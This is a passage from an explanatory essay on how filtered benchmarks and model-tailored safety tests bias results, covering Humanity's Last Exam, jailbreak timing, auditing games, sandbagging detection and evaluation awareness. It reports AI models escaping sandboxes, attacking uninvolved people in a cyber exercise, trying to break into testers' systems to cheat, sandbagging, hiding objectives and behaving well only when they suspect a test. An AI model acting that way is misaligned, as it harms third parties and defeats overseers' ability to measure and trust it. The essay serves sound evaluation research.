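If the researcher runs A again, it should get 45 of the 50 easy questions and 105 of the 350 hard ones, or 37.5% overall. A has not improved. Some of its first mistakes were bad luck, and the filter kept them. (This assumes that A's answers vary between runs. A model that always gives the same answer would score 0% every time.)

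B's score depends on which questions it finds hard. If it finds the same questions hard as A does, B also gets 37.5%. If what B finds hard is unrelated to what A finds hard, half of the 400 are easy for B and it scores 60%, as it did on the full set.

| Questions | A, first run | A, rerun | B, same difficulties as A | B, unrelated difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
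| The 400 that A got wrong | 0% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 60% |

If which questions are hard for A is unrelated to which are hard for B, B scores 22.5 points higher than A even after a rerun, although the two are equally good. If the researcher had filtered with B instead, A would have scored higher by the same amount.

### An experiment with 18 filters

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues measured how much the choice of filter matters. They used 18 language models, all tiny by today's standards, and four existing test sets. Two of the sets tested whether one sentence follows from another, and two tested everyday reasoning with multiple-choice questions.

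Their filter was more careful than the one in the example because it depended less on the luck of a single run. They partly trained a model on the task and recorded how it represented each question internally. They then trained many simple classifiers on random samples of those representations, removed the questions that enough of the classifiers got right, and repeated the process until few questions were left to remove. They scored separately trained versions of all 18 models on the questions that remained.

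The filtered tests were harder. On one of the sentence tests, most models had scored between 80% and 90%. After the researchers filtered it with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, which was only slightly better than guessing.

The models' rankings also changed with the filter. Stronger models still tended to do better on the everyday-reasoning tests, but strong filters greatly changed the order on the sentence tests. Phang and colleagues point out that some reordering is expected, since a few lucky answers can move a model several places when every score lies between 35% and 45%.

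The researchers compared each filter model's rank on the full test with its rank on the version filtered with the same underlying model. Nearly all fell several places and none rose, which luck does not explain well. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall.

There is less evidence on adversarial collection, but it is similar. For a test called ANLI, people wrote questions in three rounds to fool a model, which in the second and third rounds was RoBERTa-Large. Most of the models that Phang and colleagues tried on those two rounds scored about as well as guessing. RoBERTa-Large scored markedly worse than guessing because the writers had collected questions that it in particular got wrong.

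Question writers had targeted only two of the models in the study, so the researchers drew no firm conclusion about this way of collecting questions. They advised others to test a wide range of models and not to judge a benchmark's difficulty by the scores of the models used to filter it.

### Skills that drop out of the test

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, made the more basic objection that a benchmark for reading should cover all the skills reading requires. Filtering removes the questions that test skills the filtering model has already mastered, so nobody using the filtered benchmark will notice if a later model lacks those skills.

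Suppose that 200 of 1,000 reading questions depend on understanding the word "not". The model used for filtering gets 98% of these right and half of the other 800. The filtered test keeps the 404 questions it got wrong, only four of which depend on "not". A new model that ignores the word completely would lose up to 20 percentage points on the original test but only about one on the filtered test.

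Bowman and Dahl also worried that filtering would reward models for being "different without being better", which is B's position in the last column of the table. A new model can beat the filter model by making fewer mistakes or by making different ones, because the filter has removed the questions that would expose the new mistakes. They suggested that a developer could exploit this by training a model only on text that the filter model had never seen.

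They did see a use for adversarial questions in competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid questions that defeat each system. The equivalent in the dictation test would be to record how many languages an officer had to try before a person failed, which would distinguish a traveller who failed in the first language from one who failed in the fifth.

### Humanity's Last Exam

In January 2025, the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, the best-known recent benchmark of this kind. Nearly 1,000 academics and other experts contributed questions on subjects from mathematics to classics. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, including $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions.

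For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the organisers tried each question on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, before a human reviewer saw it. A question with an exact answer went forward only if the models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question went forward if they did worse on average than random guessing. If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the author to alter the question, for example by changing the number of answer choices.

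The organisers' later article in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), reports more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that defeated the models. Reviewers reduced these to 6,000 candidates, and then to 2,500 public questions and a private set. The article gives these scores on the public questions:

| Model | Did it screen the questions? | Score |
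|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | No | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 21.6% |
| GPT-5 | No | 25.3% |

The organisers acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design". They say the screening models scored above zero because of randomness in the models' answers, and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

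The launch scores showed that experts had written thousands of questions that the leading models of 2024 could not reliably answer as the answer key required. In the worked example, A rose from 0% to 37.5% when the researcher ran it again, because many of its mistakes were bad luck. The screening models rose only to between 3% and 8%, so most of their failures were repeatable.

But the article also concludes that the scores highlight "a marked gap between current LLM capabilities and the expert human frontier". Such a gap may well have existed, but these scores are weak evidence of it. If someone paid 1,000 people to write questions and kept only those that four chemistry professors got wrong, the professors would score close to zero too. A fair comparison would test experts and models on questions that were not selected for stumping either group.

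The 70,000 attempts to write questions the models would get wrong are arguably more revealing than the scores. Only about one in five succeeded, although the writers were experts with money at stake. This rate can't be turned into a score, because a writer could revise a question and try again.

Later scores are easier to interpret because the organisers did not choose the questions to make GPT-5 fail. They still list newer models separately because developers could have seen the public questions. They keep the private set partly to check for this.

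By October 2026 the exam was no longer too hard for the best models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, replaced the exam in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the same organisers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%, GPT-6 Astra 64% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 37%. The top two both scored 78% on reasoning questions, but 58% and 50% on knowledge questions. These scores aren't exactly comparable with the earlier ones because the questions differ, but the new selection is unlikely to explain most of the rise from single digits to 68%.

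### Wrong answer keys survive

If a question's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. A filter that keeps only the questions a model got wrong therefore keeps these faulty questions while removing sound ones.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong answer keys and the filter model correctly answers 80% of the rest. It is marked wrong on all 50 bad questions and 190 of the 950 good ones, so the share of bad questions rises from 5% in the original set to 21% in the filtered one. With a better filter model, which answers 90% of the good questions correctly, the share would be 34%. The adaptive tests of Hofmann and colleagues, by contrast, mostly avoided mislabelled questions.

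Phang and colleagues found signs of the same problem. In the sentence tests, five people had labelled each question. The stronger the filter model, the less the labellers agreed about the questions that survived. Some of these questions may have been hard and others ambiguous or mislabelled, but the researchers could not tell which were which.

Humanity's Last Exam had human reviewers to catch such errors, but Phan and colleagues did not require them to fully verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, checked the chemistry and biology questions against published literature. It judged about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

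One disputed question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The listed answer was oganesson, a synthetic element of which laboratories have made only a few atoms, but many chemists would say radon, the rarest in nature. In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, a forum user, Metacelsus, complained that the authors had chosen "gotchas" instead of deep questions. The rules did encourage this, since the models would fail trick questions as well as deep ones.

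Phan and colleagues responded with their own checks, which put expert disagreement at 15.4% for the whole exam and about 18% for a subset in biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough, which means much of the dispute with FutureHouse is about how to count disagreement. Even 15% would matter a great deal for a model that scored 8%. It also matters for the best models of 2026, because a model that gave only true answers would lose marks on every question with a wrong answer key.

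The organisers had already removed some flagged errors and easily searchable questions in April 2025, and Scale AI reported that scores stayed similar. This is unsurprising, since the models were failing nearly every question.

### Easy questions that models sometimes get wrong

Google DeepMind launched Humanity's First Exam in November 2026. It contains 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (*Humanity's First Exam*, 2026) started with "seed" questions and tried each one four times on five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They kept a seed only if at least one model failed at least once. The question also had to be easy to explain, easy for people to solve, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong.

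This is a much weaker filter than the one for Humanity's Last Exam. A question that each of the five models answers correctly 98% of the time would have a 33% chance of being included, because one wrong answer in 20 attempts is enough. The researchers then grouped each seed with three variations and scored 18 models on new attempts.

The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and all four versions of a question. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

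These results are good evidence that leading models still make elementary mistakes, especially with images, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. They don't measure how often a model will fail at the simple things people ask it to do, because the researchers looked for questions that cause failures and discarded seeds that caused none. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes a three-week public contest through which Google is now collecting more such questions, with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail.

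### When a filter helps

People who build filtered benchmarks can fairly reply that unfiltered ones stop distinguishing well between new models. Suppose two new models take a 1,000-question test. Both answer 900 of the questions correctly 99% of the time, but one gets 60% of the remaining 100 right and the other gets 40%. Their total scores are 95.1% and 93.1%, a gap of about 2.5 times the typical error from chance. On 1,000 questions as hard as the last 100, the gap would be 20 points, or about nine times the typical error.

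Bowman and Dahl accept that benchmarks need either hard questions or far more questions. They calculate that detecting a rise from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as much data as detecting a rise from 80% to 81%. But they object to using one model's mistakes to decide what counts as hard. Humanity's Last Exam gives some support to the defence of this filtering. It barely separated the models of 2024, but the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro now differ by 31 points.

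Filtering with several models makes the comparison between them fairer. In the worked example with unrelated difficulties, A and B both get about 160 questions wrong. Each scores 37.5% when rerun on these questions, so they tie again. But an equally good model C, with unrelated difficulties, would score 60%. Researchers should therefore rerun the filter models, list them separately, and avoid ranking them against models not used in the filtering.

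This penalty is smaller if the researcher drops a question only when A and B both answer it correctly. That leaves 640 questions, and A and B score about 52% when rerun, much closer to C's 60%. This rule also keeps more skills in the test, because a question stays if either filter model gets it wrong.

Artificial Analysis uses a rule like this for CritPt v2, a set of 70 research-level physics questions. It removed the 30 that seven leading models had each solved in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both can also solve the other 30, their scores on the full set would be about 84% and 78%, so the filter widens the gap from six points to eleven without changing their order. The filtered scores would not show that a model had lost one of the easier skills, but Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* still lists the full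 set as an additional evaluation, where someone could notice the loss.

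## Safety tests built for one particular AI model

People who filter a benchmark with one model usually want to compare later models. Safety testers often care about a single model that a company is about to release, so they build tests to suit it, as red teams do. An Australian officer who questioned a passenger before picking a language also fitted the test to the person taking it, so tailoring safety tests to one model needs a justification.

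### What a fixed test misses

A fixed safety test covers only the faults its designers thought of, and developers can train against it. If a company trains a model to refuse the 500 prompts in a well-known test, the model may score 100% and still answer the same requests when they are reworded. A safe model would also score 100%, so the score would no longer distinguish the two models.

Changes to a picture that a person would hardly notice can fool an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, and many researchers have published defences against this. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen defences from leading conferences and defeated all of them. No single approach would have worked on every defence. They concluded that such testing can't be automated, because testers have to tune each attack to the particular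 defence.

The thirteen defences were varied but not a random sample, so they don't give a failure rate for defences in general. Their inventors had already tried to tailor attacks to them, and knew them better than anyone. The inventors may have had less reason to keep going, since a researcher whose defence survives has a paper to publish. Testers of language models have since seen safeguards withstand familiar attacks but fail against people who study the particular system.

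Tailored tests can also help explain a known fault. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The model had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs it went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run it tried to attack uninvolved people through the software they worked on.

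Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, rebuilt the exercise in simulation and questioned the model about what it was allowed to do. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its arguments were bad. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. A fixed test written before the incident would probably not have compared the model's answers with its actions in this way.

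### Almost everything fails eventually

The obvious objection is that testers who try for long enough will break almost anything. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, acknowledges that the safeguards of every system AISI had tested could still be bypassed in some way. A rule that systems pass only if nobody has found a fault would have failed them all. With enough effort from testers, such a rule becomes like the dictation test in its last fifty years, and a fail no longer distinguishes good systems from bad ones.

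The same announcement includes a measurement that does distinguish two successive generations of models. AISI's testers found a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, in both generations. Finding one took minutes in the older generation and several hours in the newer one, roughly a 40-fold increase.

Suppose testers need ten minutes on average to break a weak system and 400 minutes to break a strong one, and that for each system their chance of success is the same every minute. The table starts from a 50% belief that the system is strong.

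| Time allowed | Weak system fails | Strong system fails | Belief that it is strong after a fail | Belief that it is strong after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 63% | 2% | 4% | 73% |
| 1 hour | 99.8% | 14% | 12% | 99.7% |
| 8 hours | Almost 100% | 70% | 41% | Almost 100% |
| 40 hours | Almost 100% | 99.8% | 49.9% | Almost 100% |

A fail in the 40-hour test is very informative if the testers record how long the system lasted, but nearly useless if they record only the word "fail". A system that lasted five hours is almost certainly the strong kind, while one that lasted five minutes has only about a 4% chance of being strong. "No fault found" is equally hard to interpret unless the testers also record how many people looked, for how long, and with what access to the model.

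A single search is a noisy measurement. On the same assumption, if two systems are equally strong, the second will take at least twice as long to break as the first in one comparison out of three. A 40-fold gap in that direction would arise by luck in only one comparison out of 41, so AISI's result is probably real even if it rests on one search per generation. But the testers may have changed as well as the models. The 40-fold figure understates the improvement if the testers had become more skilled, and overstates it if they knew the newer system less well. The best check is to have the same people spend the same number of hours on an older model.

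Testers can report a rate when they can repeat a scenario. Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, but with so few runs, the true rate in that exercise could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. Järviniemi and colleagues also found similar problems in other companies' models, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5. Without those comparisons, a reader might have thought the incident was peculiar to one model.

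### Harmful acts and bad Gaelic

Safety tests built for one model differ from the dictation test mainly because their results are relevant to the decision being made. An attack on a real software developer obviously bears on whether a company should release the model that did it, whereas Egon Kisch's failure to write Scottish Gaelic had no bearing on whether Australia should admit him. This holds even though the testers were free to choose the scenario, because the attack shows that the model can behave this way, however long they took to find out.

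Even an impossible test can produce relevant evidence of this kind. AISI once set up a hacking exercise incorrectly, so that no model could have solved it. The score was as uninformative as a failed dictation test in Estonian. But the model tried so hard to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, and set off a security alert. The officers who gave the dictation test in Estonian wanted only a blank page and recorded little else.

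A contrived scenario can weaken this relevance. Anthropic's Siren evaluation illustrates this, because its designers varied how contrived the scenarios were and measured the effect. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving models routine tasks inside sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a model can reach. The researchers deliberately weakened the sandboxes and left something outside that would help with the task, such as a password.

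Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, reports that six Claude models faced the same set of about 1,700 scenarios, without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its products. The newest models reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of the scenarios. In some versions of the task, the model was told that it had wide powers over the computer it was using, or was asked to search thoroughly and report where it had looked. When the researchers removed that text, the rate fell by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate by at most six points.

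A model that searches too widely just after reading an instruction to search thoroughly hasn't done anything very alarming. Anthropic therefore separately counted the scenarios in which a model used outside material in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. This happened in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios with the newest models, 12.7% with Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% with Mythos 5. These figures are much more relevant to safety than the 21% to 32%.

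A failure is also weaker evidence if the scenario left the model no acceptable way to act, because safe and unsafe models will then both fail, and the evidence ratio falls towards 1. In Siren, models reached outside the sandbox less often, by 7 to 33 points, when they had a tool for reporting a weakness in it. Some of the earlier failures had apparently happened because the models could only exploit the weakness or give up.

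Rarity is a weaker reason to dismiss a scenario, even if it makes the scenario sound contrived. A situation that arises once in ten million conversations would occur about a hundred times a day on a service that handles a billion conversations daily.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating a model's attack on people as important evidence of a fault even if the model believed that those people were not real. This seems right, at least when the belief is badly founded. If a model can talk itself into thinking during a test that real people are simulated, it can presumably do so outside one.

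### Models with planted faults

A test tailored to one model can be relevant and still fail to distinguish faulty models from fault-free ones, if its examiners would have found something wrong with any model. To check for this, researchers need to test fault-free models as well as models with known faults, because false alarms can only occur on fault-free models.

Suppose two teams each examine 20 models with a known fault and 20 without one. The first team reports a fault in 18 of the faulty models and 16 of the others. The second reports a fault in 12 and one. The first team catches more faults, but a fault report from it has an evidence ratio of only 1.1 and would raise a 50% belief in a fault to 53%. A report from the second team has a ratio of 12 and would raise that belief to 92%.

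The best-known exercise of this sort is the "auditing game" that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). During training, a scoring program often rates a model's answers, and the program makes mistakes. The researchers trained a model to exploit those mistakes and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, while the others could also examine its internals and training data.

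It is encouraging that three of the four teams found the hidden objective, but every team examined the same faulty model. The game's results therefore can't be used to estimate how often a team would report a hidden objective in a model that had none.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some models to underperform deliberately, or sandbag, and left others honest. A second team then tried to tell them apart. AISI describes the game as an evaluation of ten detection methods. The second team could not reliably separate the two kinds, and reading the models' replies was not enough. Further training brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

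Researchers have since built larger collections of models with known faults. *AuditBench* (2026) varies both the hidden behaviour and how strongly the model was trained not to reveal it, since a model that reveals its fault when asked is easy to catch. But attempts to plant a fault sometimes fail. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked thirteen AuditBench models before using them. To qualify, a model had to show its stated fault on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Only seven of the thirteen met these criteria, which the researchers had registered in advance.

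Their detection method, which involves retraining a limited part of a model, then worked on all seven. If someone had tried it on all thirteen and it had found nothing in the other six, it would have seemed to miss nearly half of the faults, though some of those it missed may hardly have existed. But choosing models with obvious faults makes detection easier, and the faults that worry people most are subtle. Seven successes out of seven are also consistent with a true detection rate as low as about 65%.

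*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) shows another way that knowledge of the fault can leak into a result. The paper trained "student" models from fourteen AuditBench models. An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then read between one and 50 answers and either described a hidden fault or concluded that there was none. The auditor had no list of possible faults, and it needed fewer answers to identify the students' faults than the original models' faults.

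The auditor wasn't told the students' faults, but the researchers used their own knowledge of the faults to choose which version of each student to test. They had saved each student at several points in its training and picked the version whose answers revealed its fault most readily. An investigator with an unfamiliar model couldn't make that choice, so the students' results are probably better than such an investigator would get. The study included fault-free controls, and the rate of false alarms depended on the prompt. The most common false lead was a vague, harmless-sounding goal that would fit almost any model.

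*Telling FIBS* (2026) sets a false-alarm rate first and then measures how much its detectors catch. Eight models had hidden goals and lied about them. The best of three detectors rated a lie as more suspicious than an honest answer about 94% of the time, which sounds excellent. But when the researchers set the detectors to flag at most 2% of honest answers, they caught only 39% to 43% of the lies. (All these figures are medians across the eight models.)

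Those numbers show why a rule of "one flag and the model fails" gets worse as testers collect more answers. Suppose a detector flags 43% of lies and 2% of honest answers, and the flags are independent. After ten answers, a model that always lies will almost certainly have been flagged at least once, and an honest model has an 18% chance of it. After 100 answers, the honest model's chance is 87%, so at least one flag has an evidence ratio of only 1.15. Counting the flags solves the problem, since the liar should then have about 43 and the honest model about two.

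### Models that suspect a test

Planted faults help measure how well the evaluator performs, but a model that recognises the test can still distort the result. O'Brien points out in *Evaluation Awareness* that this can make a model look better than it is in tests of both skills and behaviour.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. When AISI tested a pre-release version, in 96% of runs the model considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real work. To judge that, researchers also need to know how often it has the same thought in real use. If the rate there were 90%, the thought would have an evidence ratio of 1.07 and would be almost useless for recognising tests. If the rate were 5%, the ratio would be about 19, and the model could use the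 thought to behave well only in tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* made this kind of comparison for earlier models, using real deployment data.

A model can also consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. In its audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states to look for cases where the model did act on it. The blogger cheema (2026) quotes the results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of transcripts, the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little idea of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because the 43% figure alone doesn't show which way to correct the audit results. The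 effect may even be negligible, as it was in Hsu and Arnesen's comparison.

The uncertainty affects one of Anthropic's most reassuring results. In a sandbox test separate from Siren, with more than 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5 used material from outside the sandbox 39% of the time. Faisal gives 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance, but the fall from 39% is very large.

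If Mythos 5.2 behaved as badly as Mythos 5 whenever it did not suspect a test, and perfectly whenever it did, it would score 3.1% by suspecting a test in 92% of the scenarios. AISI's figure of 96% makes this possibility worrying, although it comes from a different test and counts every run in which the model even briefly considered that it might be in a test.

Other results suggest that awareness is not the main explanation. In Anthropic's audits, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 acted on awareness about equally often, at 35% and 36%. In Siren, however, Mythos 5.1 misused outside material in 12.7% of scenarios and Opus 5.5 in no more than 1.6%. Awareness can't explain most of that difference unless the two models acted on it at much more different rates in Siren than in the audits.

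Better training is the most obvious explanation. The Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) says Anthropic thinks that training models to respect boundaries may have helped, but has not fully established the cause. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness explains the better behaviour of models newer than Mythos 5. If the training situations closely resembled the test, the models may have learned to respect sandboxes like these rather than boundaries in general.

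Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to draw a conclusion about an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to a passage from Anthropic's safety report quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model so often voiced suspicion of being tested that Apollo did not think the tests provided much evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its assessment, the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

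### Rewriting scenarios until the suspicion stops

Models were recognising AISI's evaluations, so AISI built a tool to make its tests more realistic by imitating the environments in which people use models. An examiner can go further and revise a test in response to the model's remarks. If the model says that a scenario looks artificial, the examiner fixes whatever made it look that way and tries again until the remarks stop.

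This is a pure form of tailoring, because the model's reaction decides which scenarios are kept. Whether it improves the test depends on why the model says nothing about being tested. Suppose a model recognises 90 of 100 scenarios as tests, and mentions its suspicion 80% of the time when it suspects a test. The examiner keeps the scenarios in which it mentions no suspicion. The first column below assumes that the examiner's rewriting has removed no real clues. The second assumes that it has made the scenarios more realistic, so the model recognises only 50.

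| | No real improvement | Real improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios the model recognises as tests | 90 | 50 |
| Scenarios in which it voices suspicion | 72 | 40 |
| Scenarios the examiner keeps | 28 | 60 |
| Share of kept scenarios it recognises | 64% | 17% |
| Share of kept scenarios in which it voices suspicion on a rerun | 51% | 13% |

In both columns, the examiner could truthfully report that the model voiced no suspicion in any scenario in the final test, although in the first column it recognised almost two-thirds of them as tests.

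The last row suggests an easy check, which is to run the kept scenarios again. As with the filtered benchmarks, some were kept by luck, and a second run will reveal this. The check fails if the model consistently notices certain clues without mentioning them. The Australian department had a similar difficulty with travellers who hid their knowledge of a language. Apollo Research (2026) wants outside examiners to have access to a model's internals, so that they can look for suspicion that the model does not express.

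Selecting for silence can still make a test better, because even the crude filter can make an unsafe model easier to catch. Suppose such a model misbehaves in half of the scenarios it fails to recognise and in none of the others. It would misbehave in 5% of the original 100 scenarios, 18% of the 28 in the first column, and 42% of the 60 in the second.

The filter may also change what the test covers. High-stakes scenarios tend to look like tests, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* acknowledges that some awareness of being tested may be unavoidable in them. If 200 of 1,000 scenarios are high-stakes and the model voices suspicion in 95% of those but only 30% of the rest, the filter keeps ten high-stakes scenarios and 560 ordinary ones. The high-stakes share falls from 20% to under 2%, and a clean result then provides very little evidence about how the model acts in high-stakes situations.

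Refusals can leave a similar gap in the evidence. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* reports no confirmed sabotage by the four models it covered. But two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, often refused to take part, and a refusal gives no direct evidence of whether the model would have sabotaged the task.

The most serious danger is that an examiner sees how the model behaves while rewriting a scenario to make it less suspicious. The examiner can then choose the result, either by stopping at the first draft in which the model is unsuspicious and behaves well or by continuing until it misbehaves. To avoid this, examiners can decide in advance how little suspicion is enough, have one person rewrite the scenarios without seeing how the model behaved, and publish the results for every draft. They should also keep any bad behaviour from discarded drafts, because a model's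 suspicion that it is being tested may explain why it behaves well but is not a reason to dismiss its misbehaviour.

Examiners can also use human ratings to judge realism. For *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), five people rated each scenario, and the average for realism was 4.10 out of 5. Plausibility averaged 3.86, partly because some scenarios were deliberate stress tests. One advantage of human ratings is that they don't depend on whether the model reports signs of a test. But people may miss clues that a model detects, such as a file with an odd date, so a high rating doesn't prove that the model failed to recognize the test.

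Researchers could check whether rewriting the scenarios helps by training a model to misbehave only when it sees no sign of a test, then running it and a fault-free model through the original and rewritten versions. The rewriting has worked if the new versions catch the faulty model more often without raising more false alarms. If they don't catch it more often, the examiner has probably only learned which details make a model mention its suspicions.

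## AI developers who choose their own tests and pass marks

Unlike the officers who gave the dictation test, a company that tests its own AI model usually hopes for a pass. It also knows the model far better than an officer could know a passenger, because it trained the model and tried many earlier versions. The company may also write the questions, set the pass mark and decide which results to publish. Most public data on the safety of AI models come from the developers' own evaluations, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

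### The best of ten tests

A company that runs ten safety tests and publishes one pass gives readers almost no evidence that its model is safe. The table shows how quickly a published pass weakens as evidence as the number of tests grows. It assumes a 50% initial probability that the model is safe, and independent tests that a safe model passes 90% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time. An unsafe model's chance of passing at least one of ten tests is then 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

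| Tests run, one pass published | Chance that an unsafe model passes at least one | Belief in safety after the published pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 82% |
| 3 | 49% | 67% |
| 5 | 67% | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | 53% |
| 20 | 99% | 50.3% |

An honest engineer will get much the same result by assuming that a test is broken whenever the model fails it and fixing the test until the model passes.

The ten tests would be excellent evidence if the company published all of them. Nine passes out of ten are about 95,000 times as likely from the safe model as from the unsafe one. Five out of ten are about 18 times as likely from the unsafe one. A company with five passes could therefore publish its best result and leave readers slightly reassured, when the full record should have alarmed them. (Real tests overlap, which weakens both effects. If the ten were near copies of each other, picking the best would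 gain the company little, but passing all ten would mean little more than passing one.)

A company can also get a pass from a single test by moving the pass mark. Suppose harmless models average 40 points on a test of dangerous skills and dangerous models average 60, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. The company plans to clear any model that scores below 50. That rule clears 84% of harmless models and 16% of dangerous ones, so someone who thought a model was 50% likely to be harmless should raise that to 84% after a pass.

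But the new model scores 57, and the company then decides that 60 is a more sensible pass mark. Someone who hears only that the model passed, and assumes the old mark, will be 84% confident that it is harmless, while someone who sees the score should be about 20% confident. Publishing scores keeps readers from being misled by a changed pass mark, provided they know how other models scored.

### Private versions on a public leaderboard

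The best-documented case of picking the best result comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site ranks models by popularity, not safety. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a handful of companies could privately test several versions of a model there and withdraw the scores they did not like, and that one company tested 27 versions.

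The researchers simulated how much this helps. They created a family of model versions with an average score of 1200, generated votes for them, and recorded the highest score. With 20 versions, the best one scored about 50 points more than the expected score of a single version. On the usual scale for such ratings, voters prefer a model with a 50-point lead over a rival in about 57% of their matches. A company with a weaker family of models could overtake a company with a stronger one by submitting more versions.

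Chatbot Arena's operators answered that they had designed their policy to stop companies from reporting their highest score from testing: "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly." The software developer Simon Willison found this reply disappointing because a company could still test dozens of versions and release whichever scored highest.

Whether that is a problem depends on why the versions' scores differed. If the winning version is better than the others, the company has used the leaderboard to choose its product, and users benefit. If the versions are equally good, the winner's lead comes only from lucky votes. If real differences and luck contributed equally to the spread, about 25 of the 50 points would disappear when new visitors voted on the released version. The operators could therefore fix most of the problem by ranking the released model only on votes cast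 after its release. They could also publish how many versions each company had tried.

The operators' longer reply, LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, disputed several of the paper's facts. Singh and colleagues had put the share of open models on the leaderboard at 8.8%, while the operators' statistics gave 40.9%. That difference is relevant to the charge that the leaderboard favours companies with closed models, but not to what a company gains by submitting 20 versions.

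### Dangers named in advance, tests chosen later

AI companies do bind themselves in one respect, by publishing plans for handling catastrophic risks. Anthropic published its plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar plans, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

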